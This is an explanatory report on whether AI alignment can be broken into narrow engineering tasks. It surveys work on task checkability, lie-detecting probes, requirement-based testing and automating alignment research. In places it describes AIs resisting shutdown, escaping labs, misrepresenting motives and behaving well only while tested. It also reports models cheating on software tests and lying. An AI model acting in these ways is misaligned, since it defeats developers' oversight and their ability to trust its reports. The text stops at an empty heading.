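# Can AI alignment be broken into narrow engineering tasks that need no general philosophical ability from AI?

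## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and above all of keeping it from acting against them in ways that nobody can undo. Alan Turing was already talking about machines taking control in 1951, though the name is much younger: Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on what researchers mean by the term, trace "AI alignment" to writings from around 2016. People may not go on doing most of the research themselves. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call it a leading proposal to hand more and more of the work to AI agents as they improve, and then spend their paper on what could go wrong. (They work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body.)

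An AI system clever enough to work out how to control a superhuman AI may itself be hard to control. One way around this would be to break alignment into engineering tasks so narrow that none of them needs a dangerous system. A narrow system can do one kind of task but lacks the broad planning, self-knowledge and understanding of people that would let it cause a catastrophe. It would also lack general philosophical capability, which is the ability to reason well about unfamiliar questions that have no agreed method of answering, and to extend concepts such as honesty or harm to new cases. Whether alignment requires AI systems to have this capability depends a good deal on how broadly one defines "alignment".

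### How much alignment has to cover

Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals that go by the name "alignment". Under *task reliability*, a system is aligned if it does what its users and developers want, so a chatbot that invents facts is to that extent misaligned. *Social judiciousness* concerns whether a system, in the setting where people use it, creates or worsens bad social trends such as polarisation. *Takeover avoidance* concerns what much more capable future systems would steer the world towards. These ideals can conflict. Stopping a chatbot from inventing facts serves task reliability but also makes the system more competent, which somebody worried about takeover may not want without other safeguards. The dispute over narrow tasks is mostly about takeover avoidance and partly about task reliability.

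Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, defines the problem more exactly in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, escaping from the computers that hold it or misrepresenting its own motives. A loss of control occurs when AIs go rogue on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. Solving the problem means building superintelligent agents (far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task) and becoming able to draw out their main useful abilities safely, without losing control. He deliberately does not require "complete alignment", a stricter standard on which the AI must fully share the values that people would endorse after unlimited reflection.

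How much philosophy alignment requires depends on the standard chosen. Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that it takes no sophisticated philosophy to classify killing everyone, escaping from the lab and lying about one's motives as bad. Similarly, what a developer "intended" is harder to determine in some cases than in others. If the letter of a company's rules implies that its AI should lie about its own safety-relevant properties when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it, and the people who wrote the rules never thought about terrorists, it is hard to say what they intended. But if the letter of the rules implied that the AI should start killing all humans, Carlsmith thinks the writers would have said no at once.

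A good long-run future requires much more. Someone must eventually answer correctly which beings matter morally, what consciousness is, and what, if anything, makes a moral claim true. Carlsmith agrees that these questions are very important but denies that anyone has to answer them now, or even know now what procedure would answer them. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes a middle case in which upgraded versions of today's models make competent philosophical decisions but leave many questions unsolved, and so probably leave a lot of value unrealised. That outcome will disappoint someone who wants the best possible future but could satisfy someone who only wants to avoid losing control.

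The distinction is not perfectly clear, and manipulation is the difficult case. Direct brainwashing obviously counts as manipulation, and emotional rhetoric may or may not. But an AI that can predict how each phrasing will affect its listener has to decide what counts every time it talks. It often cannot settle the matter by asking, because how it words the question will influence the answer. Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation of people by AIs would be an existential catastrophe, so even his modest standard of safety involves some real philosophy.

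### Sorting research by how people judge it

Researchers have divided alignment work in several ways. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) separated clearing up confusions and searching for new approaches from running experiments. He insisted that the field needs both, because researchers need good concepts to know what to be careful of and good experiments to build anything in time. Readers disagreed about the boundary. One suggested that "conceptual" simply meant openly discussing superintelligence, and another asked where to put software experiments on entirely new foundations for AI. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then a head of alignment work at OpenAI, divided the tasks for an automated researcher into two kinds. The first was ordinary machine-learning engineering, meaning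 writing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second was everything else that alignment requires, including deciding which experiments to run.

The most useful division here comes from Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which sorts research by how people find out whether it is good.

In "number go up" work, progress means improving a measured quantity. The standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. Some alignment work is also like this, since a team can try to lower the rate at which a model flatters its users or cheats on its tests.

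In normal science, researchers judge work by asking whether an experiment was well designed, whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data and what it predicts next, rather than by a single number. These questions are less precise, but physics and biology have a good record of answering them. Carlsmith attributes this to constant contact with experiment and to the formal methods of mathematics. Where experiments are hard to run, as in economics, progress is harder to judge. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and calls it *empirical alignment research*, meaning alignment work whose claims researchers can test with experiments on AI models. One of his examples is the finding that language models become broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code. He thinks such research is easier than biology in some ways, because experimenters can inspect both a model's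 behaviour and its internals, at computer speed.

*Conceptual research* relies on thinking and arguing alone, because neither experiment nor formal proof can settle its questions in time. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, forecasting the long-run future and some political debate. Within alignment, he includes early descriptions of threats, proposals that nobody can yet test, overall strategies, and "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. People have a much weaker record of agreeing about such work.

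Research can change category over time. Discussions of AI systems that deceive their trainers began as conceptual work, and experimenters have since tested some of the ideas. Philosophy is only part of conceptual research. An argument that some future model will not kill everyone can be checked empirically, but only when it is too late for the result to be useful. Carlsmith notes that ethical claims can never be checked this way.

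Most importantly for this question, the scheme classifies work by how it is evaluated and ignores the skill needed to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation. So a task may be easy to check and still require exceptional ability. If experiments can verify most alignment research, that is useful for supervising it but doesn't show whether a narrow system could do it.

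### A lie detector, step by step

Bowkis and colleagues use a finer pair of terms, taken from Leike, to describe single tasks. A *crisp* task has clear criteria of success on which experts agree, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A *fuzzy* task lacks such criteria. The difference is one of degree, and a fuzzy task can be easy. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to state exactly how. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives examples closer to alignment, such as judging whether a statement is true, or whether an AI agent harmed a human somewhere in a long series of actions. Problems arise with *hard-to-supervise* tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

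An example project shows how the terms apply. Developers would like to know when a language model is lying. One approach is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) and estimates whether the model's statement is a lie. The project is to decide whether such a probe is good enough to rely on. The steps below are an illustration, not any team's actual plan, and are marked according to Bowkis and colleagues' definitions.

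| Step | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write code to record the activations | Crisp | Tests show whether it stores the right numbers |
| 2. Say what counts as a lie | Fuzzy | People disagree about misleading truths, role-play and guesses stated as fact |
| 3. Collect examples of lies and honest answers | Fuzzy | Lies told on instruction are easy to collect, but may differ from lies a model tells unprompted |
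| 4. Train the probe and score it on fresh examples | Crisp | Anyone can recompute the score |
| 5. Repeat the test on other existing models | Crisp | The same score applies |
| 6. Find out what the probe responds to | Fuzzy | It may react to tone or topic, and experiments leave room for interpretation |
| 7. Decide how many missed lies are tolerable | Fuzzy | The answer depends on what is at stake and what other safeguards exist |
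| 8. Judge what the result implies for a stronger model | Fuzzy | Nobody can safely let that model loose and watch for harm |

Three of the eight steps are crisp, but the count means little because someone else could divide the project into five steps or fifty. It matters more how much the crisp results depend on the fuzzy ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe catches 95 of every 100 lies and raises a false alarm on one of every 100 honest answers. Suppose also that the model lies once in 10,000 answers. Over a million answers, it tells 100 lies, of which the probe catches 95 and misses five, while raising about 10,000 false alarms. Those totals are arithmetic, but whether the probe is good enough depends on what the missed lies are about, since five about a restaurant hardly matter and one about sabotaged code might. And if the team chose a poor definition in step 2, the high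 score in step 4 measures the wrong thing.

The crisp steps also involve some judgement. Whoever writes the code in step 1 chooses which layers of the network to record and at which words. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated red teaming, in which one AI searches for bad behaviour in another, looks crisp but involves repeated small decisions about what to look for, how to read a transcript and how to present the results. Those decisions affect the larger judgements made later.

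A task can also be fuzzy without being conceptual. Step 6 is fuzzy, but it is normal science because a researcher can hold the tone of an answer fixed, change its honesty and see whether the probe reacts. Step 8 is the conceptual one. Bowkis and colleagues list readings of a model's internals among the *proxies* on which alignment research has to rely, because researchers cannot directly measure whether a system will act against us once it can. Somebody has to judge how much we can infer about future models from a proxy measured on today's model.

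### The engineering argument in five conditions

The argument that narrow engineering is enough for AI alignment has no standard statement. The five conditions below are this report's own reconstruction of what must be true for the argument to succeed.

1. *Split.* The work divides into tasks that somebody can state separately.
2. *Check.* People, with whatever tools they trust, can reliably judge each result.
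3. *Narrow.* A system can do each task without dangerous breadth.
4. *Recombine.* The results add up to a justified judgement that the next system is safe.
5. *Remainder.* Whatever philosophy is left over is small enough for humans to do, or can wait.

The lie detector meets Split, at least on paper. It meets Check in steps 1, 4 and 5, perhaps in step 6, and not obviously elsewhere. Narrow looks plausible for writing the code but much less so for step 6, which requires thinking up rival explanations and designing experiments to distinguish them. Recombine involves more than this project, because a finished probe would be only one part of an *overall safety assessment*, the final estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming (covertly pursuing an objective against its developers' wishes).

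Whether people can handle the remainder themselves depends on the number of projects. For a single probe, a few thoughtful people could argue out steps 2, 7 and 8 in perhaps a week. If AI systems produce thousands of such projects, the same people face thousands of such arguments, and either the remainder has to shrink or the AIs have to take over some of it.

The full argument needs all five conditions, but someone who gives one up can still adopt a different plan. Without Narrow, for example, they could use broadly capable AI systems and supervise them closely. That may be sensible, but it no longer avoids building the kind of system that originally worried people.

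### What "alignment needs philosophy" can mean

People who argue about philosophy in alignment are often answering different questions.

*Does alignment involve philosophy at all?* Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual alignment research, the broader category that includes philosophy, is basically the only kind that matters, and others who think it is basically irrelevant. He assumes that the full path to safe superintelligence needs a good deal of it. The case of manipulation suggests that at least some of this research will be philosophy proper. Even so, alignment could involve philosophy without requiring philosophical ability from AI, since humans could do all of the philosophy.

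AIs might have to do the philosophy themselves for two separate reasons. First, alignment research may require more hard judgement than people can supply in the time available. Second, an AI in use will meet situations its makers never imagined, sometimes with no chance to ask for guidance, and will have to decide what counts as honest or harmful there. The second reason would hold even if humans had done all the alignment research themselves.

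*Does doing philosophy take general ability?* Carlsmith finds current frontier models already decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates. This is some evidence that AI systems can do philosophy, but these models are general, so it does not show that a narrow system could. General ability also need not be dangerous in every case, since a system might reason well about ethics but be poor at carrying out long plans.

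Alignment needs general philosophical ability from AI only if the answer to all of these is yes. A defender of the engineering argument can therefore answer no to whichever question looks weakest, by arguing that the work involves little philosophy, that people can do the philosophy, or that it takes less breadth than it seems to. The defender also has to show that the engineering itself doesn't demand dangerous breadth, which it might even if it involves no philosophy.

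### Four positions

The engineering view is that alignment consists mainly of building, testing and repairing systems, and that people can handle the little philosophy that remains. Others, including Carlsmith, would automate the engineering first. They want to have AI systems do empirical research now and use the results to build an "alignment MVP" (an AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of the best human experts), which can then help with the conceptual part. A third camp holds that AI systems need philosophical competence before that stage, because they will be making consequential judgements about matters such as manipulation well before then. On the most pessimistic view, useful alignment research already takes dangerous general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz raises this worry in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, where he remarks that an AI able to do research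 as well as people do already sounds dangerous, whatever else it cannot do.

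## The case that alignment is an engineering problem

Mowshowitz worries about a single AI that can do everything a human researcher does. People who see alignment as engineering reply that nobody has to build research ability in that form. They also think the research has a more modest goal than critics often assume.

### Research as a collection of services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the first reply at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observes that AI developers mostly make systems that perform tasks. A translation system, for example, could become far better than any human translator without acquiring plans for the rest of the world, because translation doesn't require any. Drexler calls the work such a system does a service, and he argues that a large enough collection of services could do whatever people wanted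 a superintelligent agent for. The collection could also handle new kinds of tasks, since developing new services is itself a task that services can perform.

In the lie-detector project, for example, one system could search the literature while another proposed explanations of what the probe reacts to. A third would write the code for an experiment to tell those explanations apart, and a fourth, trained separately by other people, would look for mistakes in it. Each would get a fixed amount of time and computing power, return its result and stop. People would decide which explanation to test and whether to run another round. No system would need to have the project's success as a goal. Drexler thinks developers could also prevent the systems from colluding by building them differently and restricting what information they can exchange.

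Drexler applies the same reasoning to medicine. A collection of AI services would propose molecules and experiments, which people could approve or reject. This is meant to answer the common warning that an AI told to cure cancer might kill the patients or experiment on the unwilling unless it understood human welfare. On Drexler's view, automating medical research doesn't require anyone to define human welfare, and the same could hold for research on AI.

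This shows how research ability could come in bounded pieces, but not that developers will build it that way. Companies have mostly trained broad models and then assigned them bounded jobs, so the limits lie more in a system's instructions and permissions than in its abilities. Whether such limits hold is an empirical question. Some pieces may also need more breadth than others. Thinking up explanations that nobody has considered, for example, is a much less well-defined task than translating a text.

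### Obedience instead of ethics

Even a bounded service needs a standard of good behaviour. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was also working at OpenAI, proposes a deliberately modest one in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He wants AIs to comply with a detailed specification of what they may and may not do, rather than love humanity or derive their decisions from a few moral axioms. He points out that countries also rely on detailed rules. American laws and regulations fill hundreds of thousands of pages, and courts settle the contradictions.

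Barak calls his target "robust reasonable compliance". The AI follows its specification exactly where the specification is clear, and otherwise follows its spirit in a way that people would find reasonable. It must also keep complying when an adversary supplies part of its input, which matters more once AI agents read web pages and deal with several parties whose interests conflict. It uses moral principles only to fill gaps in the specification. The logician Kurt Gödel reportedly found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would permit a dictatorship. Barak wants an AI that could spot such a reading but would be reasonable enough not to act on it.

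Extending a rule to a case that nobody imagined when writing it is part of general philosophical capability. Barak would instead use something like a jury. An AI facing an unclear case should ask what ordinary people from the relevant community would consider reasonable, and language models are already fairly good at simulating people. He prefers this to training AIs as expert ethicists, and says he has seen no evidence at Harvard that philosophers do better than computer scientists on moral questions.

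If Barak is right, much of the apparent philosophy becomes prediction, which developers can test by describing new cases to real jurors and comparing their verdicts with the AI's. This is harder when jurors can't understand the case. A reader commenting on the essay objected that a superintelligence might take an action that benefits people for reasons beyond their understanding, which would leave no informed human verdict to predict. Barak also accepts a moral drawback. An AI that copies typical opinion would have sided against the abolitionists while they were a minority, and it would not have broken with procedure as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when his instruments falsely reported a nuclear attack.

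In a second essay, *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (Windows on Theory, 2025), Barak adds that people must be able to get accurate reports of an AI's reasoning and actions, at whatever level of detail they want. He takes his idea of a "solved" problem from cryptography. Lengthening a cryptographic key makes an attacker's chance of success fall exponentially, so modest extra resources add a great deal of security. He would like developers to be able to increase reliability in a similar way, though he says nobody yet knows how the reliability of alignment depends on the resources spent.

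Barak assumes, and chooses not to defend, that researchers will learn how to train AIs on tasks too hard for people to supervise, including honesty and obedience to intent. The argument depends heavily on this assumption. If researchers fail, he says, AI's abilities will be much more limited, and so will the risks. That holds only if developing those abilities requires the same methods as training honesty and obedience. An AI could, for example, learn mathematics from a proof checker even if no comparable checker exists for honesty.

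Barak's essays support the claim that alignment needs little ethical theory, but they give less support to the claim that narrow AI systems could do the work. In *Six Thoughts*, he doubts that an "AI scientist" will solve the problem, because powerful agents will already be in wide use by the time one exists. An automated researcher would also have to browse the web and import other people's software, both of which give attackers a way in. He expects safety to come from many overlapping defences, which take years to put in place. For example, researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a widely used security algorithm, had weaknesses, but many systems still relied on it in 2020.

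### How exact the concepts must be

According to an older argument, even obedience requires near-perfect definitions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that people couldn't build an AI that maximises paperclips even if they tried. A powerful optimiser would look for whatever most easily satisfied its own concept of a paperclip and end up with objects that people wouldn't call paperclips. Having it ask people wouldn't help, because "ask" and "say yes" also have unclear boundaries. If this is right, every concept in an AI's instructions has to hold up under unlimited optimisation, and alignment becomes a very demanding kind of philosophy.

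Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the goal is to build AIs that follow instructions safely, which leaves much more room for error than building AIs whose long-term aims anyone would be happy to see pursued to the limit. A concept has to withstand only the pressure that the actual system puts on it. An AI that generates 10,000 answers and picks the one it scores highest for honesty will tend to find an answer that the scoring gets wrong. An AI that writes an ordinary answer and discards it if it detects a lie puts far less pressure on the same imperfect concept of honesty. Carlsmith acknowledges that this second method can fail too, because a system forbidden to lie can settle on the nearest thing that it doesn't classify as lying.

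This strengthens his point that killing, escaping and lying about one's motives are easy to recognise as wrong. Those acts are clear cases, so someone with a somewhat inaccurate concept can still recognise them. Edge cases often matter less. Philosophers may never agree whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer is alive, but the features that make it a doubtful case may also mean it has less of what people value in living things. People also often get philosophical questions wrong, including everyday ones about whether a remark was dishonest, and usually recover. On this view, an AI needs exact philosophy only where a subtle error could do permanent harm, with manipulation as the main exception.

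Carlsmith is most confident in the argument for AIs of intermediate ability, the ones that would help with alignment research. The argument gets weaker as systems optimise harder. It also covers only recognising bad behaviour. An AI can classify escape as forbidden and still try it, and on the engineering view, preventing that has to be a problem for training, testing and security.

### What rockets and reactors needed

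Engineers have made dangerous technologies work before by understanding them well, in ways they could test by experiment. Enrico Fermi's group built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking graphite and uranium in layers. They measured the neutrons as the pile grew and used the trend to predict the layer at which a chain reaction would sustain itself. Rocket engineers sometimes managed with less theory. Unstable combustion kept destroying early versions of the F-1 engine, which later powered the Saturn V moon rocket, and no theory could reliably predict which designs would be stable. So the engineers set off small bombs inside running engines, watched whether the flame settled down, and altered the fuel injector plate until it did. These projects required exceptional physics and engineering, but nobody had to settle what a cause or a law of nature is.

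AI has some advantages as a subject for this kind of work. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, and that researchers can copy the code, data and models used in an experiment. They can also predict some results using "scaling laws", which relate a model's final training error to its size, the amount of data and the computing power used. These laws have held over many orders of magnitude.

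But Nguyen also writes that in modern AI, testing largely takes the place of theory. In aeronautics, testing confirms that a machine behaves within limits that theory already explains, while medicine often works with only a partial theory. AI researchers still can't say in general when a network will stay reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen adds that methods for controlling models have not improved as fast as the models' abilities. Mathematical proofs of safety would help, but they are hard to apply to large modern systems and mostly work where someone can state exactly what counts as correct.

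Aviation shows how long testing can take. About one commercial flight in 16 million now ends in a fatal accident, according to Barak, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold. He doesn't think AI developers have that long, and they can't track a single outcome such as a safe landing. Unlike the uranium in Fermi's reactor, an AI might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. The history makes it plausible that alignment could become ordinary engineering, but it leaves open whether that will happen before the most dangerous systems arrive.

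### Philosophy that became engineering

Researchers have turned some questions that once looked purely philosophical into software. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the process in MIRI's 2013 *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. Philosophers argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what, and some held that only experiments could reveal it. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed that observations alone are sometimes enough. For instance, if two things are unrelated to each other but each is related to a third, then under Pearl's assumptions the third can't be a cause of either. Engineers then wrote programs that apply such rules to a data set in seconds.

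On the engineering view, this suggests that alignment can come to need less philosophy over time. Once someone has turned a question into mathematics, a much narrower system may be able to answer it, and others can check the result without redoing the philosophy.

Muehlhauser thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into machines but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. His example is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method for predicting data that considers every computable explanation and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some very sophisticated thinkers announced that it had solved the problem of how to learn from experience, but Muehlhauser says it hadn't, for fairly subtle reasons. He feared that a similar mistake could be fatal in the first AI able to improve itself.

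adamShimi objected that this model no longer fitted the field. Many researchers doubted that the necessary formalisation was possible or that there was time for it, and if advanced AI was going to consist of neural networks, the job was to align those networks. In his view, researchers should aim to clear up confusion, with mathematics as one tool for doing so. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered in the comments that his colleagues had never meant to formalise all of philosophy. They had tried to sketch how to align an AI and had immediately run into basic puzzles, such as how a system should reason about itself. He compared their position to that of someone who doesn't know whether chess is computable and so is badly placed to design a good chess program.

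### Alignment as a problem of generalisation

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) is a recent attempt to take the step into mathematics. Its main example is a self-driving car. The *true objective* is what people want, which here is safe and comfortable driving. Nobody knows how to write that down as a formula, so developers train the car on a *proxy*, something they can measure, such as how closely it imitates human drivers. A better score on the proxy doesn't always mean better driving. A model that predicts human driving slightly better on wide, empty roads can get a better average score than a rival that is much better in rare emergencies.

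The proposal is to replace the single proxy with a large collection of specific requirements, such as stopping fully at stop signs or avoiding sudden obstacles. Each requirement has three parts: a loss function ℓ that measures how badly the model does, a distribution D of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable loss. A further distribution, T, says how likely each requirement is to come up when someone draws one at random. For a model h, the quantity to minimise is

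P[ E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ],

where x is a situation drawn from D and the requirement itself is drawn from T. In words, it is the probability that a randomly chosen requirement is one on which the model's average loss is too high. Once the model meets a requirement, doing even better on it earns nothing, so smooth driving on empty roads can't make up for hitting obstacles.

Developers can train on only some of the requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore define a "mis-alignment gap", the model's average squared violation across all the requirements in T minus its average squared violation on the ones used in training. Squaring makes large violations count for more. A large gap means that the training results understate the model's violations. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also did well in training, since a model can fail equally badly on both.

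Their main formal result gives the amount of testing needed to measure this gap. To estimate the gap to within ε, with at most a δ chance of a larger error, a tester needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² new requirements and a similar number of examples. Halving the error thus takes about four times as much testing. No method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, and the amount of testing doesn't depend on the model's size or complexity.

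An efficient way to test a sample of requirements is to test most of them on a few examples and a smaller number on many, then use the second group to correct the results of the first. Testing every requirement on the same number of examples is less efficient. A model that exactly meets a threshold will sometimes appear to violate it by chance, and results that land on the right side of the threshold can't cancel this out because the measure of violation never goes below zero. Testing more requirements doesn't remove this bias.

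A simpler theorem covers a pass-or-fail test. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and a developer wants to rule out a model whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1% of requirements. By the theorem's formula, the developer needs 600 randomly drawn requirements with 35 fresh examples of each, or 21,000 examples in total. A model that bad would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A developer who tests enough bad models will still eventually pass one, so passing doesn't mean a model is 95% likely to be good. If the developer uses the results to improve the model, the next test needs new requirements.

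This is an advance for the engineering view of alignment because it replaces a vague hope that good behaviour will carry over with something a tester can measure. But a model guaranteed to meet 99% of its requirements could still fail the one about escaping from the lab, unless the developer gives that requirement a large weight or tests it separately.

The paper also gives a training method. The developer trains a model on a weighted mixture of requirements, raises the weights of the requirements the model does badly on, and trains another. After the last round, the developer uses the whole set of models, picking one at random each time. If every round produces a model that is good enough on the current mixture, the set will meet all the training requirements on average. An individual model may still fail some of them, which matters if a single bad episode could be catastrophic. The number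 of rounds could also be a problem, because each one means training a model. With 1,000 requirements, 95% confidence and models that beat the thresholds by a weighted average of 0.1, the theorem requires about 32,000 rounds, though this is a worst-case figure and far fewer might be enough in practice.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that they don't know in general how many training requirements a model needs before it will also satisfy ones it has never seen. Developers can test whether a model has reached that point, but testing doesn't show them how to get it there. Every guarantee also depends on the choice of T. A million near-duplicate requirements may miss something important, and developers couldn't use any theorem in the paper to detect the omission. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also don't say who should choose the requirements.

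### Who chooses the target

Critics can object that the hardest part of alignment is normative rather than technical. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes the technical problem of getting values into an AI from the normative problem of deciding which values those should be. An AI might follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and these can conflict. A developer who decides that it should simply follow instructions has made a moral choice. Gabriel also argues that nobody can fully separate the two problems, because the way engineers build a system affects which values they can give it.

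The technical work supports his view. The weights in T determine how much one requirement matters compared with another, even though they look like ordinary parameters. Companies make similar choices when they train a chatbot on human preferences. Nguyen notes that the criteria they give to the people rating its answers affect how it balances avoiding harm against doing what the user wants. An engineer who sets the weights without thinking about ethics is still deciding how much each requirement matters.

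The engineering side can accept all of this. Barak would have AIs follow the rules and leave people to write them, update them and decide when to break them. Choosing the target is then a moral and political task, but it doesn't require philosophical ability from AI. Gabriel's own standard supports this view, because he looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. People have some experience of negotiating such principles through laws and institutions.

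If the choice is left to people, the wrong people may make it. Barak concedes that someone could write a specification telling an AI to do as much harm as possible. He thinks the world can survive this if responsible people control most of the computing power that runs AIs. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, he also worries about governments with an endless supply of obedient agents who would never leak evidence of illegal spying. His remedies include keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and requiring government AIs to put the constitution first. An AI with better philosophical judgement might refuse some bad orders, but Barak would rather rely on human institutions than on such refusals.

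A more practical difficulty for this reply is the number of choices. If the specification is as long as a country's laws, people will have trouble writing it and even more trouble finding its gaps and contradictions. Barak says nobody has an automatic way to find these. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and thresholds from a description of what people want, and search for missing requirements. They warn that it might share blind spots with the model it was helping to test. The agent would also have to work out what people's intentions imply in situations they had never considered, which is a large part of the philosophical ability that AI isn't supposed to need on the engineering view. People could review its proposals, but they would still rely on it to notice what they had missed.

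## The case for automating the engineering first and the philosophy later

If people must rely on an AI to notice what their rules leave out, someone has to build one with good enough judgement. Carlsmith accepts this, but he doesn't think people need such an AI at the start. He would automate the empirical research first, a plan that builds on an earlier proposal by Jan Leike.

### Leike's proposal

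Leike put the idea forward in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Humans might not be able to solve alignment completely, so he suggested aiming for a "minimal viable product", start-ups' term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Here it would be an AI that is safe enough to use for alignment research and good enough at it to help align more capable successors. It wouldn't need to be cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many more ideas at once. People can also often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have come up with, so they could ask the AI for a thousand proposals and look for the best.

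Leike thought an AI that automates alignment research could be fairly limited. It wouldn't need the open internet, and it wouldn't have to reveal everything it knew as long as it was sometimes useful. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* took the claim to be that people need only align "narrow-ish" research models slightly above human level, perhaps with no conceptual progress. The commenter thought this depended on whether a model could be that good at research without containing an agent with its own goals, and on whether companies would first build other systems that nobody could make safe without conceptual progress. Leike acknowledged that automating empirical alignment research might speed up AI development just as much, because most of the daily work resembles other machine-learning research.

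OpenAI adopted a version of the plan in 2023. Leike told AXRP that a new team under him and Ilya Sutskever would try to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post from January 2026, he recalls that some early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (practising tasks and being steered towards whatever scores well) behaved worryingly. For example, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. He still thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. One reason he gives, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, is that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve.

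### Why build an alignment MVP first

Carlsmith's version of the target is more demanding. His alignment MVP has to match top human experts at the philosophy too, so it isn't a narrow system. What Carlsmith adds is an argument that people should aim for it before they aim for superintelligence, even if they could manage without it:

1. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, since it could safely do alignment research better than any human. Some weaker systems would probably count too, and Carlsmith assumes that they are no harder to make safe.
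2. Building an alignment MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
3. So if humans could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an MVP.
4. They could then finish the job with its help, because it would do the same research at least as well and faster.
5. Even if humans could never build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they might still manage to build an MVP that could help them do it.

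The first four steps follow almost entirely from the definitions. An MVP is safe by definition, so the argument doesn't apply to a team that wrongly believes it has one. The argument also leaves open how much easier the MVP is to build. Carlsmith thinks it is much easier, because superintelligence would bring new difficulties, but he admits that someone could think nearly all the difficulty lies in building the MVP. Building a helper first isn't always sensible, either. Inventing a robot to fold one load of laundry, for example, would take far more work than folding it. Building a helper first makes sense if the original task is hard, the helper would help a lot and the helper is much easier to build than the task is to do.

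Speed is a large part of the appeal. To use invented numbers, 1,000 copies of an MVP running at ten times human speed for three months would supply 2,500 researcher-years of work. The copies would still have to wait for some experiments to finish, and adding researchers doesn't help with every problem, but human teams couldn't do nearly as much in the same time. Carlsmith's main fear is that AIs will do most of the work of making AI more capable while a small number of slow humans remain responsible for making it safe. Those humans would run out of time unless the safety work turned out to be easy.

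*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues that a company that wants AI to solve alignment is admitting it can't solve the problem itself, and is proposing to use an untried method on a problem whose difficulty nobody knows. Carlsmith replies to a similar complaint, that companies want AIs to do their "alignment homework", by noting that people rarely object to AIs doing cancer research or writing code. If AIs are better at a job, it is natural to give it to them. This is a fair answer to the suggestion of laziness, but the method is still untried, and a failed cancer drug doesn't endanger everybody. The objection is strongest as a reason to delay superintelligence altogether. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he thinks holding back AI development would remain extremely important even with an MVP, to give it time to do enough work.

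He also allows that even unlimited research at the level of top human experts might not be enough. People would then have to give up on superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers, for example by running detailed digital copies of human brains. Even then, he thinks automated research could help by producing evidence of the danger.

### Keeping people involved

People can use an alignment MVP without handing the research over to it. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the automated research is safe and good. An MVP might do excellent work only because people supervise it, and Carlsmith thinks this could remain true even of systems considerably better than human researchers.

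Supervision needn't slow research to human speed, because the AIs could keep working while people examined their results and stepped in only when they found a problem. In the lie-detector project, for instance, the AIs might already be running their next experiments while a human team was still checking how they had chosen their examples of lies. The team would have to find any serious mistake before anyone relied on the detector. If the AIs produced work much faster than people could examine it, supervision could become a formality, and a company in a race with competitors would have a reason to let that happen. Carlsmith expects developers to face this trade-off between safety and speed.

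### Judging the work and judging its source

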